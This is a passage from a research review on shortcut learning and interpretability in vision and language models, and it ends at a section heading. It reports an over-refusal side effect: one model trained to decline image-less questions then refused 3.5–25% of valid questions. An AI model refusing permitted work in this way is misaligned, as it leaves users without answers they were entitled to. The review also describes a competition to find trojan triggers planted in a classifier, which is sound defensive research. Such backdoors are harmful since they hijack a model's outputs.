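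They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch had a larger effect on the positive X-ray, and only four did on the negative one. The maps also often marked the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive X-rays. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, and again only four random patches had a larger effect.

The comparison with random patches makes this much better evidence than a map alone. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also describes maps that mark both the lungs and objects such as monitor wires, tubes and annotations. It includes no experiment that changes these objects, so the marks on them are only possible signs of a shortcut.

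DeGrave and colleagues make a good case for using such tools even when a network passes a test at a new hospital, because the test exposes only cues that stop working there. Patient positioning, for example, differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of their datasets, so a network could rely on it and still do fairly well on the second one. However, they already had good reason to suspect a shortcut in their own study, since they knew that the sources differed and that Zech and colleagues had found a pneumonia shortcut involving hospital markings. The maps helped them find which differences the network used, including the height of the shoulders, which few people would have thought to test.

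### Huskies and wolves

In the often-cited study of huskies and wolves, Ribeiro and colleagues built a faulty classifier on purpose. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a linear model that used features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

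The researchers tested whether explanations would help people notice the fault. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on pictures of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
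|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect, but nearly half of the students had thought of snow without help. No group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The students also never judged a sound classifier, and the explanations might have lowered their trust in that one too.

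The same paper has an example with text in which nobody planted the fault. A classifier distinguished online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%. Explanations of text have an advantage here because they show which words the classifier relied on. An attribution map only marks part of an image, and the viewer has to work out whether the colour, the shape or something else there matters.

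### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another from output to input, and making a new map at each stage. A map that depends on what the network learned should change.

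| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient at each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Outline of the object remains, but positive and negative values get mixed up |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one | Same as gradient × input |
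| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients on the way back through the network | Map hardly changes |

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0, as it might for a network that had learned to recognise digits.

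In an image of a white handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of zero. Gradient × input is then zero for all of them, whatever the network does. Only the digit can show up in the map, which is why its outline can survive. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that draws outlines without any training. A viewer may take a neat outline of a bird as a sign that the network recognised the bird, when the outline comes mostly from the photograph.

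*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes the test depends on the task. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So the 2018 test doesn't prove that the method is useless, since a map has little else to mark when a picture contains a single object. But passing either test is weak evidence that a method is useful, because its maps can depend on the network's parameters and still not help anyone notice a shortcut.

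### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation tools on networks with planted shortcuts and on clean networks. For example, they trained a network to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and dog breeds. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images produced the associated label more than 85% of the time, and as clean if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

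When the researchers gave a faulty network pictures with the tag, its maps marked the tag, but the maps of clean networks that didn't use the tag marked it too. The table compares gradient maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The score measures visual similarity, and 1 means the two maps are identical.

| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
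| Clean network | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the clean network's maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the faulty network's did. Someone who judged the two networks by these maps would have concluded that the clean one was faulty.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at pictures without it. The researchers concluded that the maps gave no reliable warning in that case. The maps did badly with the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. A map marks places, and some cues have no particular location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which LIME cannot explain because greying out some patches leaves the tint in all the others. Such cues also occur in real data. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) show in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*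 that contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts in COVID X-rays.

The 2022 study also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a label depends on a concept. The user supplies example pictures of the concept, such as stripes. TCAV finds a matching direction in the network's activations and calculates how the label's score changes along it. It detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but only when the researchers tested the right concept.

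Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Clean, warned | Faulty, warned |
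|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no tool was effective for people who had received no warning. The ratings support a slightly more favorable view, because maps and TCAV made these people more hesitant about the faulty classifier but not about the clean one. Still, only people who knew about the possible cues and used TCAV rated the faulty classifier below 3, the middle of the scale, even though it got almost every answer wrong once the cue appeared in the wrong place.

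*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanation tools may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. The paper evaluates a tool by comparing its explanations for networks with and without a shortcut. This comparison can show that the shortcut affects the explanations, but someone who has only the network with the shortcut may still be unable to recognise the effect.

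### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher runs 1,000 tests on noise and accepts any result that has at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will look like discoveries.

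*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT whose parameters were random. Some patterns in the activations appeared to track whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing. Other examples are the readable features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks and the maps that stayed much the same in the 2018 randomisation test.

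Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weakest of these results. For the others, the paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and accepting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. Researchers can make such copies easily, whereas neuroscientists can't randomise a brain. Anyone who searches thousands of maps for a suspicious one needs such a comparison. DeGrave and colleagues' random patches served a similar purpose by showing how much altering an arbitrary part of the X-ray changes the output.

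The paper's deeper concern is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. Classifier 2 in the example above, which recognises a picture by either the horse or the tag, shows how this can happen. One person might show it pictures without a tag and conclude that it recognises horses, while another shows it only the tag and concludes that it reads tags. Running the analysis on a random network would not settle their disagreement, because both cues have a real effect. They would have to test the cues in combination, which requires knowing about both.

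### Automatic searches and known cues in 2026

Researchers have recently tried to find shortcuts without suspecting them first. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search for them in vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of a picture. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the network's MLP layers in terms of a few features at a time. Its weights show how strongly one feature affects another. For each label, they look for features that strongly affect the label's main feature but are seldom active together with it in varied pictures of the object. The idea is that a network shouldn't rely heavily on something that rarely accompanies the object.

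In a network trained on ImageNet, the method identified graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Earlier researchers had found both. The method recovered them without anyone naming the cues, which is encouraging, but known shortcuts are easier to check than new ones. Chen and colleagues also warn that interference between unrelated features can produce a large weight between two features that are rarely active together. They use a very similar pattern to identify shortcuts, so some of the method's other candidates could be false alarms.

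They also tried to remove a shortcut in Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Switching off features connected with the background raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Switching off the same number of random active features lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. But the researchers chose the background features by comparing pictures with land and water backgrounds, which means they already knew what the shortcut was.

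Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address another weakness of maps: if a network uses one cue in some pictures and a different cue in others, averaging all the maps can hide both. Their method compares maps from three networks: the network under audit, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex, and one trained for the original task on data that balance this attribute. The method counts a region as evidence of a shortcut if the audited network and the attribute network both emphasise it and the balanced network doesn't account for the overlap. It does this for each picture, then groups pictures with similar patterns.

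Achara and colleagues studied five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, and found that a single dataset could contain several distinct patterns with different error rates. An auditor could start with the groups that have the most errors. The method can reveal unexpected places where a network picks up an attribute, but someone has to name the attribute first and train two extra networks.

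Even when researchers know the cue, removing its influence is harder than it sounds. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on pairs of pictures that differed only in whether they contained a certain cue, such as a water background. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's location and replaced them with those from the picture without the cue. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

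share removed = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

If the score is 10 with the cue and 4 without it, a replacement that lowers the score to 4.6 removes 90% of the effect, and one that lowers it to 9.4 removes 10%. Replacement generally worked in early layers, but in 86% to 93% of the pairs it stopped working at some later layer, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

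The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", refers to removing a cue from the activations partway through the calculation. The researchers kept only pairs in which removing the cue from the picture changed the score, so an auditor can still confirm a suspected shortcut by editing the picture. But editing a late layer at the cue's original location could wrongly suggest that the cue doesn't matter.

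### Blind audits with planted shortcuts

A blind audit would be a fairer test of whether the tools find unsuspected shortcuts. Researchers would plant shortcuts in some networks, leave others clean, and ask teams to say which networks are faulty and why. The score has to penalize false alarms, because a team that calls every network faulty will catch all the faulty ones. Some teams should work without explanation tools for comparison, since 12 of the 27 students in the husky study thought of snow just by looking at the pictures.

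The 2022 study had clean networks, false alarms and a group without explanations, but its participants only had to rate classifiers, not identify the cue. A 2024 competition came closer to a real search. It used a benchmark from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), based on an ImageNet classifier with planted "trojans". A trojan is a trigger, such as a fork somewhere in the picture, that makes the network give a particular wrong label. Casper, Yun and colleagues describe the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024).

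Four of the triggers were kept secret. Each was an everyday object that produced its wrong label in only 18% to 40% of cases. Five teams tried to identify them using any method. Two teams found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and one found only the spoon. People using modern tools can therefore identify a cue that nobody has described to them.

However, the teams knew how many secret triggers there were and which wrong label each one produced, so they knew where to search. They had no clean networks to judge, and the competition did not measure how often they would have reported a trigger that wasn't there. Casper and colleagues call finding trojans a basic sanity check and note that not all faults in real networks resemble trojans.

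Another part of the competition used 12 triggers that were already public. Teams had to produce pictures or captions that would help online workers pick the right trigger from eight options. With the best earlier method, workers had chosen correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and one of the teams beat that. With the help of explanation methods, people have now identified all the triggers that were objects or small patches. Triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, for example by giving it a wood-grain texture, were still hard to identify, much as blurred backgrounds were in the 2022 study.

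Both teams that found all four secret triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. One looked for concepts that affected a label in the faulty network but not in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and the other looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. A hospital checking its own X-ray classifier may have no clean version to compare it with, because any network trained on the same archive could have learned the same shortcut.

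## Do larger models take fewer shortcuts, and are they easier to read?

Hidden shortcuts are hard to find, so it would help if larger models relied on fewer of them. But if shortcuts come from the training data, the grass behind a cow is just as useful a cue for a larger network trained on the same pictures. The larger network may also be able to learn the cow's shape, but it may pick up faint cues that a small network would miss.

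The main views also differ on whether larger models are harder to read. People who blame size expect them to be. If superposition is the cause, larger models could be easier or harder to read, because they have more neurons to spread their features over but also learn more features. Cammarata expects neurons to stay readable and become more specific, as they did when he retrained InceptionV1 at different sizes. Researchers who would rather test behaviour don't need to settle this question, but they do need to know whether larger models take fewer shortcuts.

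"Larger" is ambiguous because a new model usually has more parameters, more training data and a different training method than the old one, and few studies change only one of these.

### Polar bears on grass

CLIP models learn to match photographs from the web with their captions. To classify a picture, a CLIP model compares it with a sentence for each possible label, such as "A photo of ice bear", and picks the closest. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models depend on the background. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background, using one CLIP model to find the backgrounds on which it did best and worst. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

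The researchers then tested other CLIP models. The table shows those trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures, from smallest to largest. It leaves out the model design they used to choose the photographs.

| Model | Accuracy, easy backgrounds | Accuracy, hard backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
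| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

The drop roughly halves from the smallest model to the largest. Increasing the amount of data alone had much less effect, reducing the drop for ViT-B/16 only from 20.9 points with 400 million pictures to 20.0 with two billion. Improving the data's quality helped more. A ViT-L/14 trained on the more carefully filtered DataComp-1B had a drop of 9.4 points, smaller than that of the largest model in the table.

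Part of the improvement with size may simply reflect higher accuracy, since a model that makes few mistakes has less room for a large drop. The smallest model in the table was about 1.7 times as likely to make a mistake on a hard background as on an easy one, and the largest was about 1.9 times as likely, so by this measure size brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues corrected for accuracy differently, by checking whether a model does better on the hard pictures than its accuracy on the easy ones would predict, and found that larger models still did better. Larger models clearly make fewer mistakes on both kinds of picture, but it is harder to say whether they depend less on the background.

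Models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than most CLIP models, with a ViT-B/16 losing only 10.0 points. The comparison is biased against CLIP, because the researchers chose backgrounds that fooled a CLIP model. The ImageNet results are more useful for comparing sizes within one design. The drop shrank from 18.3 points for ResNet-18 to 13.6 for ResNet-101, which differs mainly in having more layers.

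It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a separate program to cut out the animals and put them on plain grey. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, this reduced the gap between the two groups from 15.0 points to 8.5. (With another version of CLIP it fell only from 17.0 to 15.2, but that version still received the whole picture, along with a mask showing where to focus.) The gap should have disappeared if the background were its only cause, so the photographs with unusual backgrounds are apparently harder for other reasons too. Larger models may therefore be getting better at recognising difficult animals as well as at ignoring backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues more generally that a drop in accuracy need not come from reliance on the background, and that a model can be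 accurate without using the animal.

A different method also gives some evidence that size helps. *From What to How* (2025) looked inside CLIP models for components that contributed more than expected to a label, and people then inspected what those components responded to. This revealed more than 220 failures, including confusion between cranes the birds and cranes the machines. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real examples of a class from pictures that only contained a misleading cue.

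### Traces of the camera

Some cues in large datasets are invisible. Vision encoders are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Earlier researchers had found that many of these encoders register which kind of camera took a photograph and how it was compressed. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026) suspected that this happens because some subjects tend to be photographed with certain cameras and settings. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, for instance, football photographs were taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

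They first compared ImageNet with ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the association between an image's class and its compression settings was 0.047 for ImageNet and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, but in this case the larger dataset made the shortcut worse, as networks of four designs registered compression traces more strongly when they had trained on ImageNet-21k.

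The training methods also differed slightly, so Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed each picture using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 for each value of p. The higher p was, the more the network's classifications depended on compression. The network also became better at identifying the make of the camera, although the researchers had changed only the compression. It seems to have learned to detect faint traces in general.

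In another experiment, they trained CLIP models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures, which differed in how strongly subject was associated with camera settings. The set with the strongest association produced the models most affected by camera settings. Since the sets were the same size, the association caused this difference, not the amount of data. More data will reduce such a shortcut only if the new pictures weaken the association.

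Engineers can also weaken the cue without knowing which camera took each picture. Randomly changing the colours, blurring some pictures and turning others grey during training made the network much less sensitive to both compression and camera. But engineers would have to suspect faint traces in the pixels before taking this precaution, and no one could find those traces by looking at the photographs.

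### Answering without the picture

Many recent models accept a picture together with a written question. They can sometimes work out the answer from the question alone, a shortcut that an ordinary image classifier cannot take. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six standard tests with the pictures removed. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described pictures they had not been given.

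These percentages don't account for guessing. If a test has four options per question and a model scores 80% with pictures and 60% without, it keeps 75% of its accuracy. After subtracting from both scores the 25% it would get by guessing, it keeps 35 of 55 points, or 64%, which is still a large share. Asadi and colleagues also took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process pictures and trained it on the public questions from a test about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it scored higher than both the leading models and radiologists. This suggests that even a small model can exploit the wording of questions.

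Other tests gave very different results. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that performance usually falls sharply when the whole image is missing, but often doesn't when only part of it is. On 300 yes-or-no questions, the model LLaVA was right 94% of the time with the full image and 88% with some of it blacked out. Without the image, it answered "no" every time and scored 50%.

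The results differ largely because the studies test different things. A high score without the picture shows that the model can get the answer from the question alone, but not that it ignores the picture when it has one. A doctor who could guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms might still look carefully at the X-ray.

*HumanVQA* (2026) allows a better comparison between models because it put the same 960 questions to many of them, from small open models to versions of GPT and Gemini, though these models differ in much more than size. Without the images, all of them scored between 49% and 60%. With the images, they scored between 57% and 94%, so the best model gained at least 34 points from the images and the worst at most 8. On these questions, the stronger models do better because they make more use of the images, not because they guess better.

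Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training permits this shortcut. Suppose one model uses the picture as well as possible and another ignores it but makes the best possible use of the question. The difference in their average loss is

extra loss from ignoring the picture = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, picture)

where H is the lowest average loss that anyone could reach with that information. Take yes-or-no questions that the picture always settles. If "yes" is correct half of the time, ignoring the picture adds 0.69 to the loss. If "yes" is correct 99% of the time, it adds only 0.056, and training does little to discourage it.

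A larger model could still learn to use the picture for that small gain, since it can usually reduce the loss further than a small one. But the formula covers only questions that come with the right picture. Ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or wrong picture, so the loss never penalises a model of any size for answering them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with the instruction to decline. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the share of questions with a missing or wrong picture that received an unsupported answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But one of the models, over four training runs, then refused to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions that had the right picture.

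Asadi and colleagues observed that when a picture is missing, the latest version of a model can invent one more often than earlier versions did.

### Doctors and lawyers

A well-known shortcut in language models relies on overlapping words. In one standard task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. BERT got 84.5% of ordinary pairs right. HANS, a test from 2019, contains pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which share all their words even though the second does not follow from the first. BERT had learned that sentences with the same words usually agree, so on pairs like this it scored only 36.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of them it rejected with how often its rejections were right.

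Researchers who gave the training program information about the overlap in advance raised the score to 57.7, while accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 81.7%. This method works only if someone already knows the shortcut. Larger language models trained on more text have since done considerably better without such information, which fits the results for CLIP. However, HANS is no longer a good test of the newest models, because its sentences have been public since 2019 and the training data may include them or discussions of them. A high score today would not show that a model has stopped relying on overlapping words elsewhere.

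### Asking people to read image models

A model that takes fewer shortcuts could still be just as hard to read. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how readable image networks are to people. For each of 767 units (neurons or groups of copies of the same neuron) from nine networks, participants saw nine pictures that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to decide which of two new pictures activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

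More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Neither more parameters nor more training data made the units easier to read, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to read than GoogLeNet's. But the largest network was only 13 times the size of the smallest, while the largest GPT-3 model is 1,400 times the size of the smallest.

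*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) reported a flaw in this test. A participant can pick the right picture by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the new pictures shows corn, the answer must be the other one.

To measure the effect, the researchers repeated the test for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to read in the original study, where people scored 83% for it and 80% for ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order.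 The control covers only two of the nine networks. It makes the small differences between networks unreliable, but it doesn't suggest that the original test hid a large effect of size.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision transformers, so that people would judge features instead of possibly polysemantic neurons. Participants saw pictures that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they described the feature in their own words.

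The score for a click depends on p, the share of the new picture's heatmap with a lower value than the clicked spot, and on m, the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average:

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If 70% of the heatmap is below average and the value at the clicked spot is higher than 94% of it, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.9. The score needs this correction because, while some features are active in only one small spot, others are active across most of a picture, so almost any click would land on a fairly high value.

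Each description got one score for how well it matched the pictures, measured with a CLIP model, and another for how similar it was to other people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. Click scores in the table are out of 100.

| Model | Training | Click score | Match with pictures | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
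| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures without labels | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data for use in many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B on every measure. People's confidence was a poor guide to the click score, since they felt surest about the features of DINOv2, which scored lowest.

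This is mainly a comparison of training methods, because the foundation models in the study are about the same size as ViT-B. Only ViT-S and ViT-B differ mainly in size, and ViT-B, the larger of the two, was easier to read on two of the three measures and equal on the third. Two models are too few to show a trend, but this result doesn't support the idea that making a model larger must make its features harder to read.

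The foundation models may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers trained the autoencoders on ImageNet and chose features that were important for ImageNet labels, which suits networks trained to predict labels. A feature that CLIP uses for captions might be clearer on other pictures.

The best predictor of readability was how concentrated a feature was. Features active in one small part of a picture were easier to locate and describe, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures. Six models are too few to establish the paper's other conclusion, that readability is unrelated to a model's capability. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant but would be a substantial trade-off if it held in a larger sample.

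### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

The circuit for "Mary" and "John" came from a language model with 12 layers. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. They studied how the model gets from the right answer to a multiple-choice question to the matching letter, A, B, C or D. They deliberately left out how it knows the answer.

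The smaller versions of Chinchilla can hardly do this. The version with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the full model chose it 68% of the time. Researchers who study only small models will therefore never see some of the behaviour they want to explain.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer added directly to the score of the correct letter. Just 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. To check this result, the researchers recorded the outputs of these heads and layers on one question and inserted them while the model processed another. The model then mostly gave the first question's correct letter. So the methods worked on a model about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small, although the analysis covers only the last stage of the circuit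 and treats each MLP layer, with all its neurons, as one component.

It was harder to work out what the components do. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The researchers guessed that these heads look for "the second item in the list" or "the third item", and built a simplified version of them that used only three dimensions of their information. On ordinary questions, it worked as well as the full heads. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The guess therefore seems only partly right, and the heads seem to use both the position in the list and the familiar letters themselves.

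### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a model's design matters more than its size. The study compares two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Every attention head in Pythia has its own parameters, while groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share the parameters that determine what information they can find and pass on. Developers introduced this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, to save memory, and many large models now use it.

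Venkatesh switched off heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table shows how many heads this took. In the second task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. In the third, it had to complete facts such as the capital of France, limited to those that every model in its family could complete correctly.

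| Model | "Mary" and "John" | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any difference between sizes. Within Pythia, the number of heads for facts falls from the smallest model to the middle one and then rises again. But as Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, training method and how they divide text into tokens. Showing that the shared tables are the cause would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they have them.

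A low number also may not mean that a model is readable. In Qwen2.5, six or seven heads share each set of tables, so disabling one set can have the same effect as several ablations in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Switching off something that early might damage almost everything the model does, in which case the failure wouldn't show how the model handles names or facts. Venkatesh found that switching off other heads caused no such damage, but didn't check whether switching off the critical head also ruins unrelated tasks.

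### A smaller share of more neurons

The broadest comparison of sizes so far covers 23 open language models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai published it in November 2026 to test whether Goodfire's result for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, holds for others. When Goodfire kept only the strongest neurons for each token, the loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai fixed the rise at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed.

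In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
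|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. In Gemma 3, the number of neurons needed rose by about 60% on average with each doubling of the parameters. Factors other than size also matter, since the smallest Granite model needed more neurons than the largest OLMo model, which has over three times as many parameters.

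The study's recount for Goodfire's own model gives 12% or 18%, depending on the method. Both figures are still below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, but Goodfire's model is a mixture of experts, which excludes most of its neurons before the count begins.

Both sides can cite these results. Someone who thinks neurons are readable can point out that a greater share of neurons in larger models are inactive, or nearly so, on any given token. An earlier paper, *Neurons in Large Language Models* by Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, similarly reports that larger models have more neurons that are never active and more that detect particular tokens, both of which are fairly easy to explain.

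Someone who blames size can reply that the time it takes to read a model depends on the number of neurons it uses, not the percentage. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 230 hours to go through the neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 model uses for one token, and nearly 4,800 hours, or more than two working years, for the largest. A list that long would not be an explanation even if every neuron's description were perfectly clear.

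The count may overstate the rise. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller amount. If a small model's loss is 3 and a large model's is 2, the small model's loss can increase by 0.087 and the large model's by only 0.058. The large model has to meet a stricter standard, which requires more neurons.

More importantly, the study counts the neurons a model needs to keep all its predictions nearly intact, but most explanations concern one behaviour. A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for choosing verb forms in Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has measured how the size of such circuits varies across these 23 models. If circuits stayed at a few hundred neurons while the total rose into the hundreds of thousands, that growth would matter much less for explaining particular answers.

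### An experiment that could settle the question

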